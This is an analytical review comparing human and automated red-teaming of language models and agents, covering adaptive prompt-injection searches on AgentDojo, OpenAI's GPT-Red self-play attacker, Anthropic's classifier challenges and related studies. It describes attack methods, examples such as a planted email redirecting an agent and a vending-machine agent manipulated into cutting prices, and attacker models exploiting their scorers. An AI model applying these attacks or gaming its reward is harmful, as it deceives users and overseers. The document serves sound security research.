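Contest records show what people can do, but a comparison also needs automated attacks on the same scenarios. An early attempt from the company Scale AI was *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). On three defended chat models, experienced human attackers got harmful answers to 52%, 75% and 88% of 240 requests, compared with 8%, 10% and 68% for six automated attacks combined. But people could hold long conversations while the programs could send only one message, and the researchers warned against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

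Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, came closer to a matched test. They attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these, but the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Attackers who could adapt to what they saw succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For defences of agents, the researchers ran both a public contest and an automated search, and the two overlapped on 29 scenarios.

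### The contest and the search

The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does routine tasks in simulated chat, travel and office software. Each scenario combines a model, a defence, a task from the user and a harmful action the attacker wants. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They typed one attack at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They didn't know the model's real name or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points, minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it used. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also earned $200, which others could take by finding a shorter one.

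In each round of the search, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives some earlier attacks with their results and proposes eight new versions. The program tries these on the agent, a second language model scores each one from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the best for later rounds. A plain success-or-failure result wouldn't show which failed attacks came close, and the search would be little better than random guessing. The program also stores the best attacks of different lengths and kinds separately so that they don't all become alike. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

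The search was a much harder test than the benchmark's fixed attack. Across seven defences, the fixed attack never worked on agents that used GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

### A whole contest against a single run

The table gives the results for the 29 shared scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
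| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | below 69% |

The first row counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, so adding people raises this rate just as adding attempts does. If each person independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten people and 99.4% with 100 (1 − 0.95^100). In the contest, usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, but the number could still be large enough for this effect to matter.

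The search had only one run per scenario. The figure comparable to the whole group's would be the share of scenarios that at least one of many independent runs could break. Nobody measured this, but the same formula gives a rough idea. At a 69% success rate, the search broke 20 scenarios and failed in nine. If each new run had a 10% chance of breaking each of those nine, ten runs would have a 65% chance of breaking any given one, and 50 runs would have a 99.5% chance. More runs wouldn't help with scenarios the search could never break. Nasr and colleagues think it plausible that several runs would help a lot, because results varied widely between runs. Extra queries within a run helped less, since the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

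Pooling participants also affects the comparison of query counts. Nasr and colleagues describe people as collectively more efficient, with the best participant using as few as 50 queries. But the query limit seems to apply to each participant separately. If 100 people make 50 queries each, the group makes 5,000, more than six times the search's limit.

Comparing the search with individuals avoids this problem. The best participant broke about 22 scenarios, two more than the search, but another run might have put the search ahead. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and they were probably more committed than most because they chose to do so. One run of the search therefore did about as well as a dedicated contestant. However, OpenAI reports that its newer attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios in another test, compared with 13% for people.

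Even the individual comparison has less evidence behind it than 29 independent scenarios would provide, because each defence in the published contest results appears with just one pair of tasks, repeated on six versions of the underlying models. If the search is bad at one of these pairs, it may lose several scenarios. On a larger set of tasks, its success rate ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the model and defence, so the 69% partly reflects which scenarios happened to overlap.

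### Skill, effort and cost

Contest participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have sent the same text repeatedly, so their average success rate would understate what a skilled attacker can do. A person could also give up on one scenario after three tries and spend days on another, while the automated search had the same limit in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would have been more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each of the 29 scenarios.

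Uneven effort can make the contest's success rates per attempt misleading. Nasr and colleagues list these rates for 30 combinations of model and defence, along with the rates for the same model and tasks without the defence. In 17 of the 30, attacks succeeded more often with the defence in place. For example, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when a filter checked the incoming text. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. As in the LLMail-Inject contest, people may have reused winning attacks, or they may have sent shorter and shorter versions of one to earn more points.

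Participants also weren't told about the defences, but when the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence after each try. The search's advantage makes the participants' results somewhat more impressive.

As with the film reviews, people do better per attempt, but the program would probably do better per hour. Running the search also costs money for the target's replies and for the two models that propose and score attacks. The comparison covers queries but not working time or money, so it doesn't show which source was cheaper.

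### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The comparison would favour the new drug, however carefully the researchers counted the survivors. Comparing a success rate per attempt with a success rate per scenario is a similar mistake.

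They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing for the claim in question. To check this, researchers have to specify what counts as success, what goals and resources the attackers have, and how several attempts at a goal are combined into a single result. The second, measurement validity, requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. The test goals must represent the goals of interest, and the judge's errors must not favour one side.

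One of their examples fails the first condition. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it generated 392 replies to each request for its own method and chose the most promising one, while generating only one reply per request for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending plain requests 50 times each to a small LLaMA 2 model, with a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attack methods had reached 88% on the same model in an earlier study, though with a different judge.

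The comparison between all contest participants and one search run has the same fault. It can support the claim that a large contest finds weaknesses that one run misses, but not that people are better attackers than the search. The comparison with the best individual is more coherent, since both figures describe one attacker working on the same scenarios, but the differences in effort and information remain. Choosing the best of three people also favours the human side, unless the comparison also uses the best of three search runs.

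Measurement is better here than in most studies of chat assistants, because a program checks the agent's actions. The program still made mistakes, and human judges reviewed the result when a participant appealed. Participants had little reason to appeal against a success, so appeals mainly corrected successful human attacks that had been scored as failures. Nasr and colleagues mention no appeals for the automated search, though they checked successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a flaw in the scoring.

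To earn points in the contest, participants had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and still finish the user's task. The automated search only had to trigger the harmful action, and for the main results the researchers applied this looser rule to people as well. Three combinations of model and defence are listed with a 0.0% success rate, although participants reportedly defeated every challenge. Those successes may have counted only under the looser rule, or there may have been too few to show after rounding.

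*Render Before Reading* illustrates how much the definition of a successful attack can matter. Under its strict rule, a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack. When the researchers also counted attempts with wrong or missing details as successes, the success rates of a set of fixed attacks rose by up to 6 percentage points.

### Attackers that exploit the scorer

An automated attacker learns to get a high score, which may not require a real attack. In a separate experiment, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make a defended model produce a particular phrase. The attacker could choose both the phrase and the surrounding text, and its score depended on how likely the model was to produce the phrase. It soon learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This gave a high score but no useful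 evidence about the defence. The researchers recommend using scores that closely match real success and reading the attacks during training.

A similar error would do less damage in the search on AgentDojo, because the scores from 1 to 10 only guide the search, and the benchmark's program determines whether an attack worked. If the scoring model overrated one kind of attack, the search would waste queries on it and probably break fewer scenarios. The danger is greater when one model both rewards the attacker and determines the final result. Its mistakes then raise the reported success rate, and a developer who trains on the supposed successes includes mislabeled examples in the training data.

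Judge models can also be biased towards automated or human attacks when nobody is trying to exploit them. Li and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o often labelled replies to automated attacks as harmful when they answered only part of the request or were off topic. Reviewers found no harmful replies in a sample of 100 that it had labelled harmless. With human attacks, GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations that reviewers had accepted as successful, depending on the target model. Using GPT-4o alone would therefore have raised the automated success rates and probably lowered the human ones. The study avoided much of this bias by also requiring human approval.

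A judge that reads only an agent's replies can also be wrong about what the agent did. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent may appear to comply without carrying out the action, or may have effects elsewhere that its reply doesn't mention. Checking the simulated software, as AgentDojo does, can catch both.

### Adding automated attacks to experts' attacks

The defence in *Render Before Reading* turned outside text into a picture before the model read it. The paper's seven hired experts also worked on AgentDojo scenarios, all about banking, and their work cost about $20,000. The researchers also used two automated attackers. One was trained by reinforcement learning to add a short ending to a fixed text, and the other was a search in which language-model agents rewrote whole attacks.

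To combine the results, the researchers tried the attacks from all three sources on every model, with and without the defence. The table shows how many of 42 combinations of user task and harmful action at least one attack broke. The counts come from the published percentages. (The paper gives 45 combinations as the total for the three sources together, but its percentages for these four models fit only 42.)

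| Target | No defence: experts | No defence: all sources | Defended: experts | Defended: all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated attacks broke 15 combinations that the experts' attacks had missed, or four when the model had the defence. They broke no additional combinations on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. However, the automated attackers had developed their attacks only against weaker models, whereas the experts worked on all four models in the table. The automated attacks may simply not have transferred to the two stronger models.

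The table doesn't show how many combinations the automated attackers would have broken without the experts, so it doesn't establish which source was stronger. It does show that even experienced attackers with plenty of time can overlook many weaknesses. A developer who tested the undefended GPT-5.4 mini with these experts alone would have missed 15 of the 35 combinations that some attack could break.

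## Developers' reports of training on machine-written attacks

The experiments in the previous section used automated attackers to test finished models. AI companies also use them to write training data, and OpenAI has described two of these attackers.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks on the agent built into the Atlas web browser. This agent can click, type and send email for its user. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over real ones.

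In one published example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It doesn't report what people found that the attacker missed, or how often attacks succeeded before and after the training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

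### Self-play step by step

OpenAI announced a more general attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026 and has published much more about it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made it. (Wallace also led the 20-round experiment with human attackers described earlier.) GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

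Each training scenario begins as an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing a program. A threat model sets out what the attacker controls and what counts as a success. The attacker may rewrite one tool result, such as a web page or the body of an email, or change a few minor files. It may not touch the user's own instructions. Its goal might be to make the agent delete a folder or send simulated private data to a stranger. A round of training then goes as follows:

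1. The program picks a scenario and one of several defender models. It shows the attacker the goal, the user's latest message and the text that the attacker may change.
2. The attacker drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. It sees how the defender responded, often with scores from judge models, and can revise the draft and test it again a limited number of times.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If automatic checks find that this version breaks the threat model, the attacker gets a reward of zero.
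4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. The attacker gets a reward if the defender does what the attack demanded. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could earn its reward by ignoring every web page and email, which would make it very hard to attack but useless.

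A stronger defender forces the attacker to change its methods. If one trick works on 80% of attempts and another on 20%, the attacker does best by using the first, so the defender mainly faces that one in training and learns to resist it. Once the first trick works only 5% of the time, the attacker does better with the second. Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was building up skills rather than cycling through the same methods.

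Self-play alone didn't stop attackers from repeating themselves, as earlier attacker models had. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues solved this mainly by using many defenders that resisted different attacks, so that no single attack worked on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine unchanging defenders, attacks that broke one often failed on the others. Hong and colleagues had to reward the attacker for novelty to get variety, but much of the variety in Wallace and colleagues' work came from the choice of defenders.

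*Chasing Moving Targets*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, had already used self-play on a much smaller scale. One language model played both attacker and defender, and another model judged the replies. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for self-play. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The attacker can't be winning at that point, because the defender can always refuse, so if any prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would gain by switching to it. Real training stops far short of equilibrium, since the attacker tries only a tiny share of possible prompts and the judge makes mistakes. In the paper's experiments, self-play still produced more varied attacks than training against an unchanging defender, and a more robust defender than training against an unchanging attacker.

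The GPT-Red paper includes a similar comparison. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that never learned, the same attacker with the ability to test its drafts, and an attacker that trained through self-play. The self-play defenders improved fastest and ended up the most robust, which is good evidence that an attacker that keeps learning writes better training data than one that doesn't. But no defender in the experiment trained on attacks written by people.

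The attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's message and tries to make the model break a rule set by the developer. In one scenario, the rule banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked the model to reply in Chinese. The checking program would have counted an ordinary Chinese reply as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases would learn to avoid harmless replies. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used these ambiguous requests. OpenAI revised the scenarios for its later tests to remove ambiguity and make the scoring harder to exploit, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

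### 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, using scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

This seems to contradict the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, in which contest participants together broke all 29 shared scenarios and an automated search broke 69% of them. But the targets and the automated attackers were different. The search by Nasr and colleagues used an existing model without training it for the job, while OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing to train GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from, had to write a single attack without testing it, its average success rate was about the same as people's. It did much better when it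 could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still, so both the testing and the training contributed to the gap.

The two studies also seem to have counted people's successes differently. The 100% in the earlier comparison pools all participants, but the 13% can't be a pooled figure for the original arena. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks from that contest for each model and scenario, including 109 that broke GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios in the contest's two main rounds, a pooled rate of at least 35%. The 13% isn't the contest's rate per attempt either, because that was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

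Wallace and colleagues describe the results as average success rates, so the 13% is probably the success rate of individual human attacks. They may have replayed the contest's saved attacks on GPT-5.1 and counted how many worked. Only 109 of the 2,679 saved attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in the contest. If this is how OpenAI got the figure, GPT-Red adapted its attacks to GPT-5.1, while most of the human attacks had been adapted to other models. The comparison of Gopher's questions with crowdworkers' questions had the same flaw.

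OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of scenarios, the number of attempts each side made per scenario, or the exact method for counting human successes. In the original contest, GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off, and most attacks had to stay hidden from the user. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the copy kept these conditions, and if it differed on either, GPT-Red's results would be hard to compare with people's. The paper also reports that GPT-Red tended to test its drafts more often than GPT-5.5 did, but that it succeeded more often even with the same number of tests.

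Even a perfectly matched test of this kind would leave out part of what human attackers do. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the scenarios and the harmful goals, whereas a person might think of a new goal or a new place to hide an attack. Wallace and colleagues make this point in a footnote, where they warn that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human attackers.

Two smaller tests come closer to practical use. In one, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In the other test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones,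 but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. Neither test compared GPT-Red with a human attacker.

### How the training affected GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, a family of models whose flagship is Sol. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also reports that the models' general abilities didn't suffer and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

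The 0.05% result is impressive but is weak evidence about other attackers, since GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. For some harder tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and everything involving coding agents, out of the training. GPT-5.6 then resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Its robustness therefore carried over only partly to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, and the attacks still came from GPT-Red.

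It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI hasn't reported results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without it. OpenAI had also trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The sixfold reduction is therefore probably measured against a model trained on weaker machine-written attacks. OpenAI may also have changed many other things in those four months.

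There is some indirect evidence that the attacks mattered. GPT-Red had practiced prompt injection much more than jailbreaks, which try to get harmful information from a model. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.6 had simply become better at everything, its jailbreak results should have improved too. But OpenAI is still revising that test and treats the results as a rough guide, so this argument is only suggestive.

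The change was larger for one family of direct attacks, called fake chain-of-thought, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training seems to work very well once a developer knows about a type of attack and can produce many examples of it. The same may be true of attacks that people discover, if a program can then write enough variations.

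Indirect attacks remained more of a problem. GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of its attempts against Sol in scenarios similar to those of the arena, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's announcement, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts. Even at the 3.77% rate, a sizable number of attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out.

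### Whether resistance to GPT-Red extends to people

Wallace and colleagues also replayed human attacks from the 2025 arena on GPT-5.6. None worked, though the automatic scoring wrongly counted one as a success. This shows that GPT-5.6 resists those attacks, but it may not resist new ones. People had written the replayed attacks for older models, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks.

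A test published by a competitor gives a less favourable picture. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark called IPI, short for indirect prompt injection. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figure for 15 attempts was 20.8%, so the newest round of training made almost no difference on this benchmark. (If attempts were independent, a 3.1% rate would give 38% after 15 attempts. The lower figure suggests that Sol is much weaker in some scenarios than in others.)

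The two tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders.

| Model | OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, success per attempt | IPI benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

GPT-Red had the least success against Luna of the three models, but Luna was the easiest to break on the IPI benchmark. This may be because the cheaper models learned to recognise GPT-Red's style of attack without becoming much better at resisting other styles. That would be the same problem Redwood Research suspected in its injury classifier. But the differences in OpenAI's test are small, and the two benchmarks may include different tasks. The results also come from a comparison that ranked Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 first, with a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts.

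People may have written the benchmark's attacks, because its name suggests a connection with Gray Swan's contests, but the quoted passage doesn't identify the attackers. OpenAI also had experts and outside testers look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, but they tested the whole system, not just the model's resistance to prompt injection. A convincing answer would require new people to attack GPT-5.6 and a copy trained without GPT-Red, under the same rules and without knowing which was which. Bartolo's team made a similar comparison for question answering in 2021, with far smaller models and at much lower cost.

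According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI plans to keep using human attackers for attacks that unfold over several messages, where GPT-Red is weak, and for attacks hidden in images, where its abilities are limited.

### Filters trained on synthetic text

Anthropic has tested machine-written training data against new human attackers, though for a filter and not for the assistant itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that check what users ask and what the assistant replies. The team started with a constitution, a written set of rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly to do with dangerous weapons. Language models used these rules to write large numbers of example requests and replies, which programs then reworded, translated and rewrote in the style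 of known jailbreaks. The harmless examples were also important, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry might block all chemistry.

Over about two months, 183 participants then spent an estimated 3,000 hours testing an early version for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of the forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week as a challenge with eight levels. Four participants got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

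These results are stronger evidence of protection against people than a replay of old attacks would be, because participants could adapt to the filter. They show that a developer can build a useful defence mostly from machine-written examples, at least for a narrow set of topics that the developer can describe in advance. No group attacked a filter trained on human-written examples, so the results don't establish that such examples would have worked less well.

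A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, appeared in January 2026. The system evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, and runs a check that takes little compute on all traffic to decide which exchanges need a more compute-intensive one. Anthropic reports that it refuses about one in 2,000 requests in ordinary use. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The better results can't be attributed to better training data alone, because the filter's design also changed.

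### Automated researchers that choose the training data

In all of these projects, people still decided how to train the models and what kinds of data to use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave that job to AI agents. They studied ten model failures, including deception, flattering the user, giving in to jailbreaks and following injected instructions. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and the data for it, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and checked its score. It could then revise the method or try another.

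The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five safety tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, shares of 50%, 50% and 8% average 36% but have a geometric mean of 27%. If one test shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. These rules make it hard to succeed by training on a single trick. The agents' results didn't generalise when they had only one safety test to optimise.

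Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours each, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The setup gave the agents advantages over people. People submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per failure. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose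 the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. They don't treat it as a direct contest between people and machines.

The study bears on how to design training data but not directly on who writes better attacks, because neither the agents nor the researchers were asked to break a model. The attacks in the jailbreak tests, for example, came from existing benchmarks. The rules also barred the agents from writing training examples with a larger model or copying the behaviour of a stronger one, which excludes the approach behind GPT-Red. An agent might be good at inventing attacks or at choosing which data to train on without being good at both.

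Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make a good starting point. They ran 30 searches that each began with one of the researchers' ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. By contrast, human examples made the machine's output much more useful in the earlier experiments with question answering and inference. But the agents in all 60 searches had read the same published research, so even those not given a researcher's idea had many human ideas to draw on.

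## Which failures people find and which machines find

Success rates measure how often an attacker reaches a goal, but someone has to choose the goal first. People who argue for human red teaming tend to rely on this point. They often treat three claims as one: that people think of new kinds of failure, that people search the known kinds better, and that people judge the results better.

Discovering a failure, finding the inputs that trigger it, and judging the outputs can each suit a different tester. When outside testers tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, they found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A program might then be better than people at trying thousands of recordings to see which ones trigger the fault, but listeners might still have to decide which answers were close enough to the user's voice to count.

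### How instructions shape the search

Instructions partly determine which failures an attacker finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people usually start with a goal, such as making the assistant behave badly. They may also suggest topics and often limit what participants may do. Instructions for programs usually assign a role, fix the output format and tell the attacker model to ignore ethical limits, since it might otherwise refuse. People are more often assigned a field that matches their expertise, such as medicine, while programs more often get a general request for harmful output. People also tend to judge the replies afterwards, whereas many programs receive a score after each attempt and use it to choose the next one.

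Studies that give people open-ended instructions but score a program on one listed harm could make people look more inventive than they are. A person can report a fault that nobody expected, but finding any other kind of fault doesn't raise the program's score.

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving different instructions to one attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They started from five real sets of instructions written for people, including those for Anthropic's and Facebook's crowdworkers. The model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. It then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target models. Another model judged the 20,812 usable replies.

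| Feature of the instructions | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
| Narrower type with a specific request | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The gap for examples is the largest, but only two of the five original sets contained examples, and only two contained definitions. Anything else unusual about those sets could have produced the same gaps, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. The results for detail are also hard to interpret, because each area of harm had just one specific request. For autonomy, that request was to reproduce a long passage from a novel, so the drop from 19.2% to 15.3% in that area may have more to do with copyright than with detail.

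The area of harm also affected success. In the study's statistical model, switching to another area typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to another target model. These estimates are rough because there were only three areas and five targets, but they support the warning that an exercise may report few failures because its instructions were unsuitable rather than because the model is safe. A more advanced attacker model produced the same overall pattern, with higher success rates. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether human attackers are as sensitive to wording.

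### Who thinks of new harms

Microsoft's red team argues for using human testers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that safety benchmarks can't reveal new harms because they measure harms that someone has already defined. In one project, the team wondered what a scammer could do with a very persuasive language model. The testers connected a model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to build a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A program that searched for forbidden replies in a chat window would have been unlikely to find this risk.

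The example shows that people can invent a new kind of test, but the argument compares people with fixed benchmarks, not with attacker models. Microsoft also relies heavily on automation, and built a tool called PyRIT because it had too many products to test by hand.

OpenAI also argues from experience. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the imitated voice as an example of a new risk that outside testers discovered. They separately argue for the value of expert knowledge. Scientists helped test how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety, which few crowdworkers could have assessed. Experts plausibly find failures in their own fields that others would miss, but OpenAI doesn't report giving the same task to non-experts or to an attacker model.

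CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, drew a similar conclusion from talks and conversations at the hacker conference DEF CON. It argues that testers who use automation frameworks must still decide which flaws to look for. This applies to tools such as PyRIT and the British government's Inspect, which help people run and repeat their tests, but not necessarily to attacker models that generate their own ideas.

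Many earlier attack programs could do little more than repeat known tricks, but attacker models have since found methods that people hadn't reported. Examples include some of the strategies used by OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser and the fake chain-of-thought attacks found by an early GPT-Red. These findings don't prove that people couldn't have found the same attacks, especially since the Atlas attacker could read reasoning that outsiders never see.

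These attacks, though, were new ways to cause known kinds of harm. OpenAI had already decided that an agent shouldn't obey instructions planted in an email, and the attackers found new ways to make it do so. Training against attacks requires finding such methods, but that is different from noticing a new kind of harm, such as a voice model's ability to imitate its user.

Models can also help choose goals. In its 2024 work on automated red teaming, OpenAI used a GPT-4 model to generate specific kinds of illicit advice that an attacker might seek, within a category that people had supplied. Similarly, in Gopher's search for leaked phone numbers, the researchers chose the target and the model wrote the questions.

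People also miss whole categories. None of Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to misuse the assistants' ability to write code. None of the studies here directly compared human and machine inventiveness. That would require giving both the same open-ended instructions and having judges count the new kinds of harm without knowing whether a person or a machine found them.

### Human seeds and machine expansions

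Ahmad and colleagues also value outside testers for their knowledge of regional politics and culture. Microsoft seems to agree. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) describes an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. Both companies base this view on experience, but a study of image generators offers a partial comparison.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful pictures. For example, the prompt "Friday Prayers" produced pictures of Muslims only, although other faiths also hold Friday services. The prompts came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest whose participants also described their strategies. The researchers picked 1,000 prompts, split equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They sorted the strategies into seven types, including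 vague wording, negation and replacing one place or group with another.

Seed2Harvest gives four language models a human-written prompt (the seed) and one of the strategies. The models write 20 new versions for each pair, and a program keeps four that differ from one another. That makes 28 new prompts per seed, or 27,650 in total after some refusals. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while the contest had taken months.

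Five image generators then produced a picture for each new prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that each of three classifiers flagged as unsafe.

| Source of prompts | Nudity detector | Stable Diffusion filter | General classifier | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Machine, seeds only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Machine, strategies only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
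| Machine, seeds and strategies | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

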